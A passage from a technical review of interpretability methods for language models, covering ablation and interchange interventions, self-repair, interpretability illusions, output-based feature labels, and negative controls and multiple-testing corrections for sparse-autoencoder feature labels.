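The three kinds of ablation can also disagree. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on most text and 6 on days of the week. Setting it to zero removes both the extra 1 that distinguishes days and the 5 that later layers receive on all text, and the model may fail just because the 5 is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. SAE features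 are an exception, since they are zero on nearly every input.

Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the texts supplying the new value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every text mentions a day, the ablation removes which day it is but keeps the fact that a day is mentioned. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about swaps between two prompts. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden can reveal components that distinguish the two, but not components that respond to political leaders in general. Researchers therefore need to choose the second prompt as carefully as they would a near miss. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices unstated, although the results depend on them.

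### Swapping one year for another

The years example from Huang and colleagues shows how an interchange intervention works step by step. To test a unit labelled "years" with the prompt "The year after Y is", a researcher would do the following (the activations are invented):

1. Check that the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001.
2. Run the model on the 2000 prompt and record the unit's activation on the year, say 7.1.
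3. Run the model on the 2023 prompt, where the activation would normally be 2.4, and overwrite it with 7.1. The later layers then compute their values as usual.
4. Read the answer.

If the model answers 2001 after the swap, the unit carried the year. If it still answers 2024, the model didn't depend on this unit alone. An answer such as 1987 or "the" would mean the swap disrupted the calculation without transferring the year. Ablation can't distinguish a unit that carries the year from one whose removal only disrupts the answer, because removing either makes 2024 less likely.

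For a unit $a$, a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the claim is

$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

where $M$ is the model's answer and the arrow means that the unit takes its value from $s$. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

### Do labelled neurons affect the answer?

Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27 percent of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital.

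Since swapping a single neuron rarely changes an answer, the researchers swapped groups within a layer, from 1 percent of the neurons to all of them. They chose each group at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels matched the concept, or by how much more strongly the neurons activated on the concept than on other words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, though they had more effect on numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of them, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

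The comparison with activations somewhat favours the activations, because the researchers measured them on the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from other text. The comparison with random neurons doesn't have this problem, and it is stronger evidence against the labels. Someone who used these labels to decide which neurons to edit would usually have done as well by picking at random.

However, a poor result on one task doesn't prove that a label is wrong, as the two features for green showed. A neuron labelled "numbers" might help with dates but not with miles. A neuron could also signal that a word is a number without encoding its value. Huang and colleagues accept that some untested task might support a label, but argue that each failure should reduce confidence in the label.

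### Ablation on good and bad sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, combined ablation with minimal pairs. They looked for SAE features that fire on grammatical errors and lower the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Their sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs for 13 grammatical phenomena. An invented example of such a pair is "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table".

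The researchers tested six models: GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. At four depths in each model, they calculated how much more strongly each feature activated on bad sentences than on good ones, and chose the features with the largest differences as candidates. They set the candidates to zero and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. They repeated this with an equal number of random features.

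If the candidates detect errors, the ablation should meet three criteria:

- Bad sentences become more probable, and by more than when random features are removed.
- Good sentences hardly change. The limit is an average of 0.05, and the change should not differ significantly from the change with random features.
- The effect on bad sentences is larger than the effect on good ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer. The figures in brackets count only those that also passed the study's statistical test.

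| Model | Bad sentences more probable | Good sentences stable | Larger effect on bad | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 (9) | 6 (6) | 10 (5) | 2 (1) |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 (13) | 4 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 (13) | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 (8) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 (10) | 1 (0) | 8 (4) | 1 (0) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 (6) | 2 (1) | 9 (3) | 1 (0) |
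| Total, of 78 | 61 (59) | 19 (12) | 30 (15) | 4 (1) |

Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 is a typical failure. Removing the candidate features raised the log-likelihood of bad sentences by 0.263, making them about 30 percent more probable. But it also raised the log-likelihood of good sentences by 0.229, or about 26 percent. The features seem to make many sentences less probable, whether or not they contain an error.

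Two of the criteria are flawed. One is meant to test whether ablation has a larger effect on bad sentences than on good ones, but its formula compares the two sentences' probabilities after the ablation instead of how much each probability changed. A phenomenon can therefore pass because the model already preferred the bad sentences. In GPT-2's detailed results, the ablation shifted the balance towards the bad sentence for 12 of the 13 phenomena, but only eight are counted as passes, and those eight include the one phenomenon where the balance shifted towards the good sentence.

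The statistical test for good sentences is also too strict. For irregular word forms, removing the candidates changed good sentences by 0.016 on average, while removing random features changed them by 0.029. Removing the candidates did less harm, but the phenomenon still failed the test because the difference was significant.

Correcting these flaws would probably produce more passes, but the results still wouldn't support the idea of a pure error detector. In GPT-2's detailed results, good sentences changed by more than 0.05 for 10 of the 13 phenomena. Even without the statistical tests and the faulty formula, only 15 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon met the remaining two criteria in the same layer.

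Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have missed the right features, the SAEs may have merged them into others, or the models may spread the information over several layers. They also found no feature that worked for all the phenomena. Removing only the best candidate didn't help much, so the effects on good sentences don't come merely from removing 15 features at once.

A grammatical sentence is a near miss for the label "grammatical error". If the researchers had ablated features only on ungrammatical sentences, they would have found the expected effect in 61 of 78 cases, even with random features as a control. Ablation studies therefore need near misses as much as activation studies do. For a unit labelled "Monday", a researcher could compare the effect of ablation on sentences about Monday with its effect on sentences about Tuesday and about an app called Monday.

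Setting a unit to zero has no effect on an input where it is already at zero. If ablation doesn't change the model's output on near misses, that may therefore only confirm that the unit doesn't fire on them. A further check is to keep the input fixed and vary the question. Given "The shop reopened on Monday, 6 April", ablating a "Monday" unit should make the model worse at naming the day but not the month.

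### When ablation hides a real role

Ablating a unit can also change very little even though the model uses it, because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the model's score for its preferred answer, and separately by how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

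For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some MLP layers that normally lowered the preferred answer's score lowered it by less.

Suppose a layer adds 4 to the score for "baseball", and a later layer adds 1. If the later layer adds 3.5 when the earlier one is removed, the score falls by only 1.5. Ablation correctly measures the effect of removing the earlier layer, but 1.5 is a poor estimate of the 4 it was adding.

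Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and on some prompts it more than made up for the loss. One cause is the rescaling step just before the output. Removing a head changes the overall size of the activations, so rescaling changes how much the other components affect the output.

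Both studies removed layers or attention heads, so they don't show how often models compensate for the loss of a single neuron or SAE feature. But several features often respond to the same concept, so if one Arabic-script feature is removed, others that fire on the same script may make up for it. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore also measure the unit's direct contribution and try removing similar units together.

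### When an intervention creates the effect

Interventions can also make a unit look more important than it is, most simply by doing general damage. Strong steering may have done this in the study of "reasoning" features, where it pushed a model's science score below chance. Nearly any task gets worse when activations are far outside their normal range, so a drop on the labelled task is weak evidence for the label unless performance on other tasks stays the same.

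Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a less obvious problem, which affects interchange interventions on directions. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Changing $h_1$ does not affect the network's output. Changing $h_2$ would, but $h_2$ is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher swaps in values from a run where the input was 5.

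| Value swapped in | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum $h_1 + h_2$ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the sum has to become 5 while the difference between $h_1$ and $h_2$ stays at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The swap activates a dormant path by giving $h_2$ a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes as if the sum normally carried the input.

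Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 small. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and stops just as John is giving some milk to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". The team trained a search method to find a direction that carries the order of the two names, so that swapping its value would make the model prefer "John". In one MLP layer, swapping the value of the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8 percent.

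To test for a dormant path, the researchers split the direction into a part that later layers can read and a part that later layers can't. Swapping only the readable part reduced the preference by 13.5 percent, so most of the original effect had depended on the unreadable part. Swapping a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. Swapping only the readable part of that direction reduced it by 127.5 percent.

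Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the input in the tiny network. The readable part kept only 20 percent of the effect and gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

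That figure depends on the length of the vector used for the swap. The length is normally 1, but Wu and colleagues didn't rescale the readable part to that length. If they had, both $h_3$ and the misleading sum would have given the full 5. Without rescaling, the sum gives 2.6 and looks better than $h_3$. Either way, the test fails to identify the misleading direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in an example this small, because a change of coordinates can exchange the roles of the directions.

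Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction was a discovery. Swapping it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream, and they would treat such a low rate as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate an effect. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, a fall to 0.5025 halves its preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half the preference, even if that doesn't change the answer.

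In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this may only train the direction to produce one answer. They argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

Both teams find that the residual stream carries the order of the names and that the MLP layer carries almost none of it, and both expect directions like the disputed one to be common. They disagree about whether a path that becomes active only during an intervention is a fact about the network or a mistaken interpretation of it. Makelov and colleagues have the better case if a label is supposed to describe what a model does with ordinary text, because the model doesn't use the path on such text. The distinction might not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model.

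### Labels for what a unit does

The interventions so far have tested whether a unit's output fits a label that describes the inputs on which it fires. But a unit's effect may need its own label, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

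The team wrote labels from outputs in two ways. The first method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a label. Neither method requires searching a large dataset for top-activating examples.

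To test a label against outputs, the team steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A language model then picked the set of texts that best matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Labels written from outputs usually did better on this test than labels written from top-activating examples, which were usually better for predicting which sentences activate the feature. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. With the best of these, the language model picked the right texts only about 66 percent of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45 to 50 percent for those in MLP layers.

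The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23 percent, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 percent, the labels had no clear relation.

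Labels based on outputs can be useful even for features with no known activating examples. In some SAEs for Gemma 2, up to 29 percent of features had never fired on the dataset used to study them. Researchers wrote prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of these features in the residual stream but only 9 percent in MLP layers. The features that activated had looked dead only because the dataset lacked the right inputs, and a single token was usually enough to activate them.

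In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens that its direction promotes. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers of Gemma 2 tended to have high input scores, and those in late layers tended to have high output scores.

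One early feature fires on the word "primary". Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who tested the "primary" label by looking for that word in the steered text would have rejected an accurate description of the feature's input. By contrast, steering with a late feature for "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

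Choosing features by output score also improved steering on AxBench, a standard test. Arad and colleagues report a gain of two to three times over earlier published results for SAEs. The gain over their own unfiltered features was smaller, with the score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Prompting the model to write about the concept scored over 1.07 in both.

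### Can researchers predict the effect?

Intervening on every unit for every task would take too long, so it would help to know in advance which units matter. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to work this out from the weights alone. One set of an SAE feature's weights determines which activations make it fire, and another determines what it adds to the model's activations when it does. Comparing each set with the model's vocabulary gives a list of tokens the feature responds to and a list of tokens it promotes.

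The researchers called a feature semantic if the tokens on its list were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out clearly from the rest. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent set of tokens. The share depends on the researchers' cutoffs, and the definition favours features for single words, such as "freezer" or "trust". A feature for functions that add numbers might not meet the definition even if its label is correct.

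They then set 100 semantic features per layer to zero and measured the change in the score of each feature's main token. As a control, they removed another feature that fired at the same place and had a direction of similar size. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. This confirms that the weights predict a real effect. However, a large effect on these tokens is not surprising, because the method selects features that point towards particular tokens.

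Other features mainly affect attention, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Some change which tokens the model draws on at the current position, and others make the current token more likely to be drawn on at later positions. When Liu and Deng removed features that seemed specialised for the first role, the median effect on attention in the next layer was at least 43 times that of removing a control feature. A list of promoted tokens would not show a feature's effect on attention, and a label written from top-activating examples could also miss it.

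Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether activations can predict the effect of an intervention. Researchers often choose features whose activations vary most closely with some behaviour. One such method ranked features of Gemma-2-9B for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

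Suppose two numbers in a network are equal on every natural input, but only one of them affects the output. The other predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it does nothing. Testing on more natural text can't reveal which one affects the output, because the two are always equal there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that activations and outputs on natural text don't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction they never take on that text.

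Someone with access to the model's weights can do better by calculating gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. If an intervention changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, and $F(H)$ is the output, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The calculation takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

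Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the score of the answer in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear probe fitted to the features' activations was right in only 17 to 35 percent. It did worse than chance mainly because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Its score was also low partly because it used only the last token of each prompt, and many features fired only on earlier tokens. Gradients describe small changes well, but when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, most gradient-based predictions were off by more than half.

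These results can be reconciled with the audit of GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues found that activations were a good guide to which neurons mattered, but they compared activations with random choice and with GPT-4's labels, not with gradients. Guo and colleagues found that features chosen by gradients had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, in every model and task they compared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering. Activations can narrow the search, and gradients can narrow it further with little computation, leaving a manageable number of units to ablate on both the concept and its near misses.

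## What counts as an adequate negative control?

Removing a "Monday" feature may make a model worse at naming the day, but this is weak evidence for the label if removing a random feature hurts it just as much. Removing the random feature is a negative control, a comparison in which the effect should be absent if the claim is true. It tests one rival explanation, that removing any feature would have hurt the model. Even if the control shows no effect, the "Monday" feature might respond to every weekday, or the researcher might have tried 10,000 features and reported the best.

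Whether a control is adequate therefore depends on what else could have produced the result.

| What the researcher varies | Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Other units, random directions | Any unit would give this result |
| Label | Shuffled labels | The score would be high whatever the label said |
| Label | Sibling and parent concepts | A neighbouring label fits as well or better |
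| Stimulus | Near misses | The unit responds to something that accompanies the concept |
| Model | The same procedure on an untrained network | The pattern comes from the text, not from anything the model learned |
| Method | An SAE with random parts, or a retrained SAE | The method produces features like this anyway |
| Judge | Blinding, no label, fresh data | The judge would have agreed anyway |
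| Selection | Separate data, correction for many tests | The unit is the luckiest of thousands |

### Other units

The easiest control is to repeat the test on units that shouldn't pass it. The labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons did better than this control, but the patterns found in the sentences that most strongly activated BERT's units did not.

Choosing random units as controls takes some care, because a network's activations vary far more along some directions than others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs partly from random numbers. SAEs with uniformly random directions explained 43 percent of the variance in one model's activations. SAEs with random directions drawn to match how the real activations vary explained 57 percent, so the uniform directions are the easier control to beat. For a single feature that fires on one token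 in a thousand, a good comparison is another feature that fires about as often and as strongly.

### Other labels

Shuffling breaks the link between a label and the data while leaving everything else in place. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to images. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. A language model then wrote a label from the captions and activations of five images, and used it to predict the activations on ten others. For 100 features of an SAE trained on bird photographs, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.35, and it fell to -0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

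A shuffled control rules out the possibility that the procedure produces high scores even when there is no relationship to find. But shuffling destroys every relationship at once, so almost any partly correct label will score better than the control. For example, if a feature responds to feathers but is labeled "beaks", the label will still do better than chance, because feathers and beaks are both found on birds and not in the sky behind them.

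A proposed label is harder to tell apart from control labels close to it in meaning, such as its siblings and parent, so it is harder for it to outscore them. For "Monday", the siblings are the other days and the parent is "days of the week". Suppose the feature fires on the name of any day, and the test set has 50 sentences about Monday and 50 that mention no day. "Monday" and "days of the week" both get an F1 score of 1, so the test can't separate them. After adding 50 sentences about other days, "days of the week" still scores 1, while "Monday" falls to 0.67.

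Researchers who train probes have used shuffled labels as a control for longer. A probe that learns to recognise nouns from a network's activations may have found something the network represents, or it may have memorised which words are nouns. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

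| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. The control also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

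Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't contain information about random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, so activations that encode the word contain everything a probe needs to predict the tag. A high score on the control may therefore show that the word is easy to read from the activations, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

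High selectivity is weaker evidence that a network encodes a property than a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests. Even if it relied entirely on equals signs, a probe trained to separate worked mathematics from ordinary web text would easily outperform one trained on random labels.

A shuffled-label control is better when it preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, so any advantage the real probe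 has over it must come from something else. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. A similar control for a "reasoning" label would shuffle labels only among passages with the same subject and format.

### An untrained network

Labels can also describe a model's input text rather than anything the model has learned. Vision researchers had this problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos recount a 2018 study which found that many such maps hardly changed when the researchers reset all the network's parameters or trained it on images with shuffled labels. Many also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps had looked convincing because people find edges meaningful.

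Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent test on SAEs. The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The researchers used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

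- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appeared.

They sampled 100 features per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the version given noise in place of embeddings scored near chance. In the smallest model, the trained network had a clearer advantage. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

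The noise version helps explain the result. A random network still gives a token the same embedding each time, and an SAE can recover that regularity. Replacing the embeddings with noise removes the regularity, and the scores are no longer good.

To check whether the features were really alike, the team measured how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

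$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and such features are the easiest to label.

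SAE researchers seem to have accepted the result but disputed its meaning. A comment under the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who thought the findings were valid but partly caused by the labelling procedure. Karvonen and other colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't show that SAEs learn anything from trained models, which leaves open that they do.

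Whether a feature's label is evidence of learning depends on what the label claims. If a feature in a random network fires only on "Monday", the label "the word 'Monday'" is correct, but it isn't evidence that training taught the model anything about Monday. A feature that fits the label "any day of the week, in any language" would be evidence of learning, because random embeddings don't relate "lundi" to "Monday". To test this, one can search the untrained network for the feature that best fits the same label and compare it with the trained network's feature on the same inputs, including near misses.

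### An SAE with random parts

The SAE may have learned very little even if the network has learned a great deal. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest as usual. The table shows results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

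| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single feature, chosen from the whole SAE, can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

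The team also had GPT-4o-mini write labels for 200 features of each SAE, then use the labels to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed close to random.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs, but that is true only if you pick the best baseline separately for each measure. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on accuracy and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the baselines perform equally well.

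The baseline with the best label scores is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. More importantly, this SAE has a fully trained encoder. A label written from activating examples describes when a feature fires, and the encoder is free to learn that.

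The SAE with a random encoder is the right control for such a label, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features having label scores above 0.7. Those features still show that a label can score fairly well even when the encoder hasn't learned when a feature should fire, particularly when the inputs that shouldn't match are random text rather than near misses, as they were here.

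On Llama-3-8B, one random baseline explained none of the variance and classified texts exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, where the trained SAE scored 0.527. The causal editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets full marks on the second part. The real floor on that model is therefore close to 0.49, and scores near it mean very little. Without a control that should fail, a reader would probably take 0.5 for a moderate success.

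Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and examining the gap on each measure separately. But these measures average over many features, so they can't show whether a particular label is right, and a random baseline may well contain some features with accurate labels.

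Retraining is a more direct check on a particular feature. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and looked for one-to-one matches between their features. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of features in the 5-million-token version had a strict match in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29 percent in the 50-million-token version. Label scores showed no such trend, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher.

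A feature's label can still be accurate if the feature doesn't reappear in another SAE, since the label describes only that feature. But if another SAE divides the same activations differently, it is risky to claim that the model has a single internal variable for the concept. There is better evidence for the Arabic-script feature, because an SAE on a separately trained model contained a close match.

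Repeating the measurement matters too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard set of SAE tests, partly by rerunning them on the same SAE with different random seeds. He found two of the tests so unreliable that he advises against using them, and the others noisier than researchers had assumed.

### The judge

Human or automated judges can agree with a label for reasons unrelated to the unit. Activating excerpts may resemble each other so closely that a judge could sort them without a label. The control is to ask for the same judgements with the label removed, much as Zimmermann and colleagues tested some crowdworkers without reference images.

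Another useful control is an input that doesn't activate the feature at all. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two features and then predict their activations on new images. Six of the 20 images in the survey were controls of this kind. A language model doing the same task recognised four of the six, and seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them. A judge who sees a little of the concept in every image will fail on these, but a test with only top-activating inputs would not reveal that error.

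The inputs should also be new. The judge shouldn't know which inputs made the unit fire and, ideally, shouldn't know which label the researcher favors.

### The best of 16,384

The dead salmon in the forum question's title comes from a brain-scanning study in which thousands of uncorrected tests seemed to show activity in a dead fish. Anyone who searches an SAE for a feature that tracks a concept faces the same arithmetic. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them has any real link to the concept, and the researcher tests each one at the usual 5 percent level. The number that pass by chance will be about

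$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

If 50 features have a real link and the test detects all of them, about 867 features will pass, and 94 percent of those will be false discoveries.

The strictest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) below about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5 percent. The correction also discards real links too weak to meet that threshold.

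Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes usually control the false discovery rate instead, meaning the expected share of false discoveries among the features they select. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate. It then selects the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$ and 50 strong real links, it would select about 55 features, of which five or so would be false. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in particular ways, and SAE features often overlap.

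Splitting the data is simpler. The researcher searches all 16,384 features on one half, picks a single candidate, and tests only that one on the other half, where an ordinary 5 percent test is valid. If the researcher picks ten candidates, each would need to pass at 0.5 percent. Each document should go entirely into one half, because two sentences from the same article are hardly independent. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of how strong the link is, whereas the link for the top-scoring feature in a large search nearly always looks stronger than it is.

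Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs, which takes the overlap between features into account. For every feature, a program generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without looking at the concept. A classifier then receives both sets. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to the fake, the feature's score is

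$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method selects features that score at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

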